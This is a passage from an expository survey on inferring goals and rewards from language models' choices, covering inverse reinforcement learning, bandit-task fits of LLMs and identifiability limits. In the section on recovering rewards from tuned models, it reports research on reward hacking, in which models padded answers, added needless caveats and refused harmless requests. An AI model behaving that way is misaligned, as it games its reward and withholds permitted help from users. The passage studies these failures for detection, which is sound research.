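Replacement costs the same and has the same result whether the engine is fresh or worn, so its *Q* is equal in both states. The value of a fresh engine must therefore exceed that of a worn one by ln(0.53 / 0.05), or 2.36. The two costs now follow from the log-odds of replacement in each state:

- For a fresh engine, ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −(replacement cost) + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.36, which gives a replacement cost of 4.0.
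- For a worn engine, ln(0.53 / 0.47) = (running cost) − 4.0 + 0.9 × 2.36, which gives a running cost of 2.0.

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, turned this idea into an algorithm for larger problems. The algorithm builds a matrix from the estimated choice probabilities and the transition probabilities and inverts it once. Evaluating each new guess at the rewards then takes only some multiplication. On simulated navigation tasks, the algorithm ran up to five times faster than a standard method that solves the whole problem for every guess, and it recovered rewards of similar quality.

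The method needs a lot of data, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. If a short record happened to show the network replacing 3% of fresh engines instead of 5%, the estimated costs would be 4.8 and 2.3. If the record showed no such replacements, the calculation would fail, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. An analyst studying a network can often avoid this problem by placing it in any state as many times as needed, or by reading the probabilities directly from its output.

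Both methods treat the discount factor as known and fix the cost of running a new engine at zero. Without such restrictions, many reward functions would fit the same choices equally well.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Between 2008 and 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed an influential version that reaches the same equations from a different starting point. The analyst lists features that might matter, such as the number of replacements and the number of months with a worn engine, and totals them over the record, discounting later months. Many policies would produce the same totals. Of these, the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, whose actions are as random as possible given what has happened so far, in order to assume nothing about the decision maker beyond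 what the totals require.

Solving this problem gives each feature a weight, and the weighted features act as a reward function. The resulting policy is the softmax policy above, with values that satisfy the smoothed Bellman equation. If the current weights produce fewer replacements than were recorded, the algorithm makes replacement more attractive and recomputes the policy. The gap between recorded and predicted totals is the slope of the log-likelihood, so the algorithm stops at the softmax model's maximum likelihood estimate. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues used an early version to model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes.

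Economists and computer scientists explain the randomness in choices differently. In the economists' account, the decision maker always takes the best action, but the analyst cannot see some of its reasons. In the maximum-entropy account, the decision maker itself randomises. This is true of a language model that samples its answers from its output probabilities, but not of one running at temperature zero. An analyst cannot tell from the choices alone which account is right, because the fitted probabilities are the same.

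### Planning by language models

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a planning model to language models playing three games in which private and shared interests conflict. In one game, players draw on a common resource that they can exhaust. The planning model's utility function covers the player's own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the state of the environment. Other parameters describe how the player turns these preferences into actions. They include a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, the precision of choice, a tendency to repeat the last action and a rate of lapses unrelated to value.

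These parameters matter because the same action can have different causes. A network that takes too much from a common resource may give little weight to the other players, or it may not look far enough ahead to account for the resource running out. A researcher who assumed perfect planning would interpret both as selfishness. Models that estimated preferences and decision-making together predicted held-out choices better than models that assumed optimal planning. However, some parameters overlap. For example, a discount factor of zero gives the same predictions as always looking one step ahead.

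Unlike the smoothed Bellman equation, Abels and colleagues' model adds randomness only to the current choice and values the future as if the player will take the best action at every later step. Under this assumption, the network in the engine example would replace 62% of worn engines instead of 53%, with the same costs of 2 and 4. An analyst who made the wrong assumption about future randomness would therefore misestimate the costs.

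Researchers can also estimate discounting from single choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard 27-item questionnaire to estimate a discount rate, *k*. A sum delayed by *D* days is worth 1 / (1 + *kD*) of its face value, so a higher *k* means less patience. Versions of Claude and Gemini both had an estimated *k* of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At these rates, a delayed sum loses half its value after 625 days for the networks and after 77 days for people. The questionnaire states every amount and delay, however, so answering it takes no planning. A network could appear very patient on it and still look only one step ahead in a game.

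### Game-playing programs as structural models

Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, argued that the developers of three game-playing programs had used versions of these methods, mostly without the economists' terminology. Board games suit this comparison because the rules fix the transitions and the aim is to win. The developers lacked a way to value positions because the games are far too large to solve exactly.

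IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the pieces on the board and the safety of the king. The developers adjusted its 8,150 parameters by hand until it played well enough. Economists call this calibration, as opposed to estimation from recorded choices.

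Bonanza, a program for shogi (Japanese chess), had 50 million parameters, too many to adjust by hand. Its developer, Kunihito Hoki, estimated them from about 5 million moves in 50,000 professional games. For each setting of the parameters, the program searched ahead for the best move, and Hoki used a logit-style regression to compare its choices with those of the professionals. Igami identifies this as Rust's nested method, with a limited search in place of a full solution. Because there were fewer moves than parameters, Hoki had to impose extra restrictions.

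Igami compares AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, to Hotz and Miller's approach. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves in 160,000 online games, in effect estimating their choice probabilities. The network correctly predicted 55.7% of moves in games it had not seen, compared with 27% for a simple logit model. DeepMind then improved this network through self-play, simulated many games between copies of the improved version, and trained another network on 30 million of the resulting positions to predict the winner. Igami equates this step with a 1994 extension of Hotz and Miller's method, which simulates future choices to estimate values. This comparison is looser because the simulated players were stronger than the experts whose games DeepMind had used. The resulting values therefore reflect the improved program's chances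 of winning, not the preferences behind the experts' moves.

Igami's interpretation shows where each program's numbers came from and what its developers had assumed. Bonanza's and AlphaGo's developers, for example, treated all the experts in their data as a single player with one strategy, and ignored the clock and attempts to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

However, it explains much less about the programs' own play, because the analysis treats each program as a behavioural model fitted to human experts. Bonanza's parameters summarise how professionals appeared to value positions. AlphaGo chose its moves by combining a network that predicted moves, a network that predicted winners and many simulated games, so an estimate of what experts would do does not by itself explain why it made a particular move. Igami also points out that a deep neural network has no economic meaning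 by itself, even when the quantity it estimates does. The later AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it largely falls outside the comparison. To find a compact rule for AlphaGo's play, an analyst would have to record its moves and fit a new model to them.

### Learning from results

The planning models above assume that the decision maker already knows the odds. In a bandit task, which takes its name from slot machines, it has to learn them by trying options and seeing what they pay. The usual behavioural model keeps a running value for each option and updates it after every result:

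new value = old value + *A* × (reward − old value).

The learning rate, *A*, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far the value moves towards the latest reward. Suppose option X has a value of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and X pays 1. Its new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The model then turns the values into choice probabilities with the softmax formula. If option Y is still worth 0.5, the chance of choosing X next is

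1 / (1 + *e*^(−*τ* × (0.6 − 0.5))),

where *τ* is the inverse temperature, a fitted number that sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value. With *τ* = 5 the chance is 62%, up from 50% before the reward. If X then pays nothing, its value falls to 0.48 and the model favours Y slightly.

This learning rate describes how the network adapts within a context, not how it was trained. In training, the same term means the size of the steps by which a network's weights change, but in these experiments the weights never change. The prompt lists all the earlier choices and results, and the network processes the whole list again before each choice. A fitted rate of 0.2 therefore measures how strongly recent results in the prompt affect the next choice. In the example, the latest reward from X has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. Finding out whether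 the network computes anything like a running value would require examining its internal signals.

To fit the model, a computer replays the record with trial values of *A* and *τ*, updates the option values after every result and calculates the log-likelihood. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, showed that this is harder than fitting an ordinary logit model because the problem is not convex, so a search can stop at a local maximum instead of the global one. They found a faster method that lets the influence of past rewards follow any steadily declining pattern, instead of shrinking by the same proportion each time.

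The learning rate and inverse temperature can also be hard to separate. When both options' values start at zero, the first reward of 1 shifts the log-odds by *A* × *τ*. A learning rate of 0.2 with an inverse temperature of 5 therefore has the same immediate effect as 0.4 with 2.5, and only later choices can distinguish the two pairs.

### Language models in bandit tasks

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) fitted this model to versions of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The networks chose repeatedly between Planet X and Planet Y to find gold coins. In one task, both planets gave coins 25% of the time. In the second, one planet gave coins 75% of the time and the other 25%. The researchers ran each task 200 times at each of four sampling settings, with 100 trials per run.

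The networks almost always began with X and rarely switched. When both planets were equally rewarding and the temperature was zero, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, each network chose the same planet 80 or more times out of 100, whereas people in an earlier study split their choices about equally on average. This persistence did less harm in the unequal task, where Gemini at temperature zero received about 74 rewards per run, close to the 75 that a player would average by always choosing the better planet.

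The average fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 in the equal task and between 0.17 and 0.33 in the unequal one. The inverse temperature was less informative. The researchers had capped it at 5, and in the equal task every average estimate was above 4.998. Its reliability across runs was close to zero because the estimates were all near the cap and hardly varied. In the unequal task the averages were also near the cap, except for Gemini at the most random setting, where the estimate fell to about 0.93.

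Wang and colleagues interpret the estimates at the cap as genuine determinism, though they acknowledge that the model may be missing something. How often DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after losses gives good reason to suspect that it is. A planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has an average value of about 0.25. If the other planet is still at its starting value of zero, an inverse temperature of 5 implies only a 78% chance of staying, yet DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97% of losses. A habit of repeating the previous choice, whether or not it was rewarded, could explain the difference, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one to the model. This might also change the learning rates, which come from the same fit.

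Learning rates from different decision models are not always comparable. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five language models the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw from four decks of cards and try to work out which ones pay in the long run. All five had higher estimated learning rates than people. The low rates in the bandit study don't necessarily contradict this, because the parameter has nearly the opposite meaning there. Li and colleagues used a decay rule that multiplies each deck's old value by the learning rate, *A*, before adding the new result. A high rate therefore means a long memory in their model but a short one in the bandit model.

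Ordinary bandit tasks also make it hard to tell why a player repeats a choice, since the same choice both earns a reward and provides information. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two by counting only the player's final guess. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds to find the one that showed red 90% of the time instead of 50%. Some buttons were unavailable in some rounds, which helped distinguish players who followed the evidence from those who just repeated their earlier choices.

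Their behavioural model starts from the correct Bayesian calculation and allows for departures from it. One parameter controls memory, so that a player can give too much weight to either recent or early evidence. Others control how closely the button presses and the final guess follow the player's beliefs. Across eight networks, allowing more written reasoning reduced losses from poor final guesses by 10.9 percentage points on average, but losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. The fitted parameters also moved closer to those of people.

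### Recovering a reward from a tuned language model

Writing a response is a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt and the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the longer text. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, training a language model to copy example responses is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The log-probability of each token combines an immediate reward with the change in expected future value, so a token can be probable because it raises that future value.

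Analysts can also treat the whole response as a single action and compare a language model before and after tuning. Developers often tune language models with a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They adjust the language model to score well while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. In theory, the best solution to this problem satisfies

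reward = *λ* × ln(probability after tuning / probability before tuning) + a constant for each prompt,

where *λ* is the strength of the limit. Suppose tuning raises the probability of one response from 2% to 8% and lowers that of another from 2% to 1%. The first response must then have a reward 2.08*λ* higher than the second.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this relationship to estimate rewards from sampled responses alone. For each prompt, they took one response from the tuned model and four from the original, and trained a new network to give the tuned model's response the highest score. The unknown constant cancels in this comparison. The resulting scores describe what tuning changed and leave out preferences the original model already had.

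To test the method, the researchers tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and compared the recovered scores with the true ones. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then tuned fresh copies of the original model with the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new copies over the first tuned models in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In a separate comparison, a copy trained to imitate the tuned model's responses won 38.5% of the time.

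The researchers also tested the method on known cases of reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. One case was synthetic, one involved padding answers, and one involved refusing harmless requests. They broke the recovered reward into thousands of features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to examples of hacking. They found 22 such features for padded answers, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats.

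A score based on the flagged features ranked a hacked response above an ordinary one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 68 to 72% for the original reward model's score. Flagging the features required roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so the method is less useful for problems that nobody has noticed yet. When the researchers retrained the language model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, on harmful ones.

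## Different rules that produce the same choices

Statisticians say that a rule, or a set of parameter values, is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out from the alternatives under consideration. For example, if every hotel room with a view is also on the higher floor, the separate effects of view and floor are not identified, however many choices the analyst records.

Too little data is a separate problem, which more data of the same kind can solve. For example, bounds on willingness to pay narrow as the analyst tries more prices. When identification fails, the analyst needs a different kind of data, such as choices that include low-floor rooms with a view.

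One way to tell the two problems apart is to assume that the analyst already knows the policy, meaning the exact probability of every action in every situation. Any remaining doubt then cannot come from a small sample. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study sequential decisions this way, separating the estimation of a policy from the inference of rewards from it. In the bus-engine example, the policy consists of two numbers, the probabilities of replacing a fresh engine and a worn one. The model behind it has nine: four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust make a similar count for any number of states and actions, and conclude that a policy does not determine the model behind it unless the analyst adds restrictions.

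### A weighted sum or a stopping rule

Suppose a network chooses between two hotel rooms, each of which may have free cancellation, club access and a harbour view. It might add 4 points for cancellation, 2 for the club and 1 for the view, then take the room with the higher total. Or it might compare the rooms on cancellation first and, if only one offers it, take that room regardless of the other features. If the rooms tie, it compares them on club access and, if they tie again, on the view. Psychologists call this second procedure lexicographic, because dictionaries also order words by the first letter that differs.

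The two procedures choose the same room in all 28 possible pairs. Cancellation is worth 4 points, more than the club and the view together, and the club is worth more than the view. The room that is better on the first attribute that differs therefore always has the higher total too.

When attributes are yes-or-no, some weighted sum always reproduces the choices of a lexicographic rule, but some weighted sums produce choices that no lexicographic rule can. For example, if free cancellation has a weight of 4 and the club and the view have weights of 3 and 2, a room with the club and the view beats a room with only free cancellation by 5 points to 4, and no lexicographic order reproduces all the choices that these weights imply. Choices over yes-or-no attributes can therefore rule out every lexicographic rule, but they can't rule out every weighted sum if the policy is lexicographic.

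Graded attributes can separate the rules. Suppose hotels have ratings from 0 to 10 for reviews, location and breakfast, with the same weights of 4, 2 and 1. Hotel A scores 7, 5 and 5, and hotel B scores 6, 9 and 5. A lexicographic rule that starts with reviews picks A, while the weighted sum picks B by 47 points to 43. But steeper weights would make the rules agree again. If the ratings are whole numbers, weights of 121, 11 and 1 match the lexicographic rule in every pair, since one extra point for reviews outweighs the largest possible deficit on the other two. An analyst can show only how steep the weights would have to be. If a lead of 0.1 on reviews beats a deficit of 10 on location, reviews must count for more than 100 times as much.

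The network's letter probabilities provide another test if the analyst assumes something about the network's errors. In a logit model with weights of 4, 2 and 1, a room with only free cancellation is chosen over a room with nothing 98% of the time, but over a room with the club and the view only 73% of the time. A lexicographic rule decides both cases on cancellation alone, so the two percentages should be equal if its error rate is constant. A lexicographic rule that errs more often when the other attributes favor the other room could still produce 98% and 73%.

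Psychologists ran into this ambiguity when they modelled physicians' judgements with both a regression, in which a strong sign on one cue can make up for a weak sign on another, and a "fast and frugal" model, in which it cannot. The two models fitted the judgements equally well. Both suggested that the physicians used few cues, disagreed with one another, and reported using cues that differed from those in the models. These findings are safer than a claim about which procedure the physicians used, because they hold under either model.

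The researchers favoured the fast and frugal model partly because it was easier to explain to physicians and partly because it was more psychologically plausible. The second reason is weak for a language model. A busy physician saves effort by stopping early, but a language model processes the whole prompt even when the first attribute is enough to decide.

### Rewards that leave a policy unchanged

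In sequential decisions, even a fixed procedure leaves room for different goals. Under the softmax policy, the probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the *Q* values of its actions. Adding the same number, *c*(*s*), to every *Q* value in a state leaves those differences alone and raises the state's value, *V*(*s*), by *c*(*s*). Putting the raised values into the smoothed Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives

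new *r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) − *β* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *c*(*s*′).

The new reward adds a bonus of *c*(*s*) for being in a state and subtracts the expected, discounted bonus for the next state. Over a long sequence, each subtraction cancels the following month's bonus. This leaves only the first month's bonus, which the decision maker receives whatever it does.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note the converse, that every reward function producing the same softmax policy has this form. The analyst can choose any number, *c*(*s*), for each state. In the engine example, setting *c* to 0 for a fresh engine and 2 for a worn one gives the second column of costs below. The third column comes from choosing *c* so that both states have a value of zero, which makes each action's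 reward the logarithm of its probability.

| | Original costs | Shifted costs | Costs from log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a fresh engine | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Replacing a fresh engine | 4 | 4 | 2.99 |
| Running a worn engine | 2 | 1.80 | 0.76 |
| Replacing a worn engine | 4 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Fresh engines replaced | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Worn engines replaced | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Worn engines replaced in the bus's last month | 12% | 45% | 53% |

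All three sets of costs fit the recorded decisions perfectly. They differ for the last month before the bus is scrapped, because they split the advantage of a new engine differently between the current month and later ones. In the third column, all of that advantage is included in the current month's cost, so replacing a worn engine looks 0.12 cheaper than running it, as in the single-choice model.

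Analysts usually deal with this by fixing some rewards in advance, which is called normalisation. The earlier calculation of engine costs assumed that running a fresh engine cost nothing and that replacement cost the same in either state. Together, these assumptions rule out every alternative to the original costs. More generally, if the discount factor and transition probabilities are known, knowing the reward of one action in every state is enough to recover all the others. For a shopper, that action might be buying nothing, with a reward of zero. However, Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong normalisation gives wrong rewards even though the model still fits perfectly.

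Comparing two policies' total rewards doesn't require a normalisation. From the same starting state, the bonuses and deductions change every policy's total by the same amount, so the difference between two policies' totals is the same for every reward in the family. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies with the log-probabilities in place of the unknown reward. An analyst could estimate how much replacing every worn engine would raise or lower the network's total reward, as implied by its choices, without knowing its reward for any single action. This works only while the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. As with the coefficients in single choices, the estimate is in units of the choice noise.

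Cao and colleagues prove that if a decision maker has the same rewards under two discount factors, or in two environments with sufficiently different transitions, its two policies determine the rewards up to a constant. In the engine example, there is no future to consider in the bus's last month, so the log-odds of replacement depend only on current costs. They are −2 for a worn engine and −4 for a fresh one. In ordinary months they are 0.12 and −2.94, so considering the future adds 2.12 to the log-odds for a worn engine and 1.06 for a fresh one. From these increases the analyst can calculate how much more a fresh engine is worth than a worn one, and then all four rewards, up to the same constant added to each.

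The second setting also provides a check. A fresh engine that is kept has a one-half probability of being worn next month, while a worn engine that is kept is certain to be. The future should therefore count exactly twice as much in the decision about a worn engine, and 2.12 is twice 1.06. If the ratio were different, no single set of rewards could explain both policies under the assumed model. A different ratio could easily arise with a language model, since a prompt that mentions scrapping the bus may change more than how much the future counts in the network's choices.

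*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into a calculation that an analyst can do before recording any choices. When only the discount factor varies, the analyst writes the transition probabilities for each action as a matrix and subtracts each of the other matrices from the first. The rewards can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the number of independent rows in the result is one less than the number of states. For the engine, subtracting "replace" from "keep" gives the rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). The second is twice the first, so there is one independent row for two states, and the condition holds. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make dependent rows look independent, so the calculation can give the wrong answer when the probabilities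 are estimated.

In some problems, no number of environments is enough to identify the rewards fully. Suppose the state also includes the weather, which changes from month to month regardless of what the network does. A preference for dry months would never affect a decision about engines, so no record of such decisions could reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards are never fully identified when part of the state evolves independently of both the actions and the rest of the state. Economic problems often include such variables, for example customer demand or stock prices. We can predict what the network does about engines without knowing its preference for dry months, but we can't judge how well off it is in a given month. Rolland and colleagues also show that rewards are easier to recover when they are limited to a weighted sum of chosen features, because there are fewer numbers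 to determine.

An analyst without a trustworthy normalisation or a second setting can keep the whole set of compatible rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error over that set, instead of picking one reward arbitrarily and treating it as the truth. The size of that error measures how uninformative the data are for the question. The same record can be adequate for one question and useless for another. For example, the ordinary months determine the difference between two policies' totals exactly, but compatible rewards can produce almost any replacement rate in the last month.

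### Beliefs and costs

Those calculations take the network's beliefs about engines as given. When beliefs are also unknown, they can trade off against costs even in a single decision. Suppose a network reads patients' records, reports each patient's risk of a disease, and recommends treatment when the reported risk is above 20%. Treatment is worthwhile if

risk × cost of a miss > (1 − risk) × cost of a false alarm.

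At a risk of 20%, the expected harm from a miss equals the expected harm from a false alarm if a miss is four times as bad, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The natural conclusion is that the network weights misses four times as heavily as false alarms.

This conclusion assumes that the network acts on the risk it reports. Suppose it instead acts on twice the reported odds. A reported risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the network acts on odds of 1 to 2, or a risk of 33%. The expected harms of the two choices are then equal when a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm. If the network acts on four times the reported odds, it treats the two errors as equally bad.

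In every case, the factor by which the network inflates the odds, multiplied by the ratio of costs, equals 4. The recommendations determine only this product. Records from more patients would locate the 20% threshold more precisely but would not separate the two factors. The network's exact probabilities would not separate them either, because in a logit model the logarithms of the two factors add up to a single constant.

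Checking the reports against the outcomes does not show whether the network acts on them. If 20% of patients with a reported risk of 20% turn out to have the disease, the reports are accurate, but the network may still act on something else. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations. Applying this to the network would assume, rather than show, that its belief is 20% and its cost ratio is four.

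Beliefs become easier to identify when the payoffs are known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred servers' beliefs about how serve direction affected their chance of winning a game. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

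An analyst can try something similar with a network by stating the costs in the prompt. If the prompt says that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and the network recommends treatment above a reported risk of 33%, it appears to double the reported odds. But the network might not adopt the stated costs, in which case the result is again a product of two unknown factors. The analyst can avoid costs altogether by offering the network a bet, with a choice between a prize if the patient has the disease and the same prize with a stated probability. Suppose the network reports a risk of 20% for a patient and switches to the second option once the stated probability exceeds 33%. It then acts on double the odds it reports, at least in bets. Applying that figure to treatment assumes that the network uses the same odds in both tasks.

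### Planning and goals

Mistakes in planning can look like differences in goals. Abels and colleagues could compare selfishness and short-sightedness as explanations because they had limited the ways a player could plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst could learn without such a limit. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the core of their argument applies to any policy.

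Armstrong and Mindermann divide a decision maker into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the decision maker's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows the environment and the policy perfectly, to set aside problems caused by limited data.

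Any reward function is compatible with any policy if the planner is unknown. Suppose a network replaces every worn engine and keeps every fresh one. It could have any goal, even a preference for keeping worn engines, if its planner produces this same policy whatever the goal. The analyst therefore can't use behaviour to narrow down the reward without assuming something about the planner. Observing the network in every possible environment would not resolve this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity between reward functions when the planner is known.

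Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their next premise is that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They give three, which they call degenerate:

- The planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything.
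- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the network actually does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the network actually does and 0 for anything else.

The three degenerate pairs are simple because any compatible pair already contains the policy. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", extracts the policy, and another turns it into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

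A sensible observer might explain a network's choices by saying that its goal is to keep costs down and that it plans a few months ahead. The policy stays exactly the same if the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it again before planning. Under this second explanation, the network's goal is high costs, but it is systematically bad at achieving them. The second explanation is only a few instructions longer than the first, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

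The final premise is that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and argue for it informally. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving such an account from behaviour.

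Critics have attacked this last premise. An explanation can contain more information than a policy without being more complex, because the shortest program for the policy may itself derive the policy from the sensible explanation. If a person really does plan to achieve goals, describing the goals and planning may be the most compact way to describe the behaviour. Critics also say that the argument proves too much. It would seem to show that simplicity cannot help physicists find the laws of nature, since a "law" that merely lists every event is compatible with any history of the universe.

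The first objection is a good one, and it leaves open whether simplicity favours the degenerate explanations over the sensible one. It is much weaker against the reversed goal, because even if the sensible explanation is the shortest of all, the reversed one is only a few instructions longer, and the exact difference depends on the programming language. The comparison with physics is less damaging. A theory that lists events is useless for predicting new ones, but here the analyst already knows what the decision maker would do in every situation. The analyst still has to work out which parts of the behaviour reflect goals and which are mistakes, and the answer doesn't change the predictions.

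Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate explanations. Counting the running time of the program does not exclude the first degenerate pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself, and a small change to the programs keeps the other two from being excluded. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an explanation could still meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest.

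### Evidence beyond the choices

People do infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational that do not come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. One example is that a decision maker is reasonably good at getting what it wants. This rules out the reversed goal and the third degenerate pair, in which every action is the worst available, but not the first two pairs, in which every action is perfect. Excluding those requires another assumption, for instance that the reward depends on outcomes, such as costs and breakdowns, and not on whether an action matches the policy.

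Analysts who fit models to networks routinely make assumptions like these. When a language model tends to choose the first hotel in a list, they give position its own term instead of counting it as part of the hotel's value. The choices alone don't justify this, because a network whose goal was to pick the first option, and which did so skilfully, would produce the same data. The analysts are assuming that position is no reason to prefer a hotel. That is sensible for a travel assistant, but it would be wrong if the user had asked for the first suitable result.

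Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how many assumptions of this kind an algorithm would need to interpret people. In an optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences let it make sense of everything people have written about the subject and learn the rest from that. In a pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for the labels to generalise, so the algorithm would make large errors wherever it lacked labels, and greater intelligence would not fix them. Armstrong points out, for example, that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay has almost the same form as a matter of taste, and looks quite different from other biases such as hindsight. Which scenario is closer to the truth is an empirical question. Networks pose a further difficulty, because people's intuitions about bias come from experience with other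 people.

Calibration replaces some of these assumptions with data. The analyst observes behaviour in tasks where the goal is known, learns how goals and behaviour are related, and applies this to tasks where the goal is unknown. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict rewards from examples of behaviour, without any model of planning. The network performed close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of flawed planning. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. They also proved that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no method can do better on average than this one.

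This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose analyst never learns the true reward in any task. It also depends on the behaviour being of the same kind in the new tasks as in the calibration tasks, though Schwarzer and colleagues do not need to know what kind that is. Suppose a network looks only one step ahead in a hundred games with stated goals, then exhausts a common resource in a new game. Calibration would suggest that it is short-sighted. But if it looked further ahead in the new game, the correct explanation would be that it cared little about the other players. Choices in the new game alone cannot confirm that the kind of behaviour has stayed the same.

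Analysts of neural networks may also know how the network was trained. If developers rewarded a network for keeping buses running cheaply, a preference for low costs is a more natural hypothesis than a preference for high costs combined with terrible planning. Training history can therefore favour one explanation over another that predicts identical choices. It cannot establish that the network's goal is the one its developers rewarded, because training favours policies that score well, and they can do so for many reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that some apparent human biases might count as rational if human goals matched evolution's, but that the two clearly differ.

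Examining the decision maker's internal workings can help more directly. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he will probably win. Armstrong and Mindermann write a program for each motive, and both programs call, although one is written to win the hand and the other to lose it. Reading Alice's program would show which one she is running. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards might also show this, but interpreting her play would require further assumptions about how she plans.

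Reading the program works only if its parts mean what their names suggest. Both programs have a variable labelled as the chance of winning. The money-seeking program calculates it from the cards, and Alice calls when it is above one half, while the other program calculates it from Bob's behaviour, and she calls when it is below one half. A trained neural network has no labels, so an analyst who finds an internal signal that rises before the network calls still has to find out whether it represents the chance of winning, the chance of losing or the decision to call.

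## What the estimates mean when the behavioural model is wrong

A behavioural model is misspecified when none of the rules the analyst considered produced the network's choices. Maximum likelihood estimation does not detect this. It selects the rule in the chosen family that makes the observed choices most probable, so it produces estimates and confidence intervals whether or not the family contains the network's rule.

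### The closest member of the family

The model that maximum likelihood selects is the one closest to the network's policy, by a particular measure of closeness. Suppose the network chooses option A with probability *q* and a behavioural model predicts *p*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

*q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

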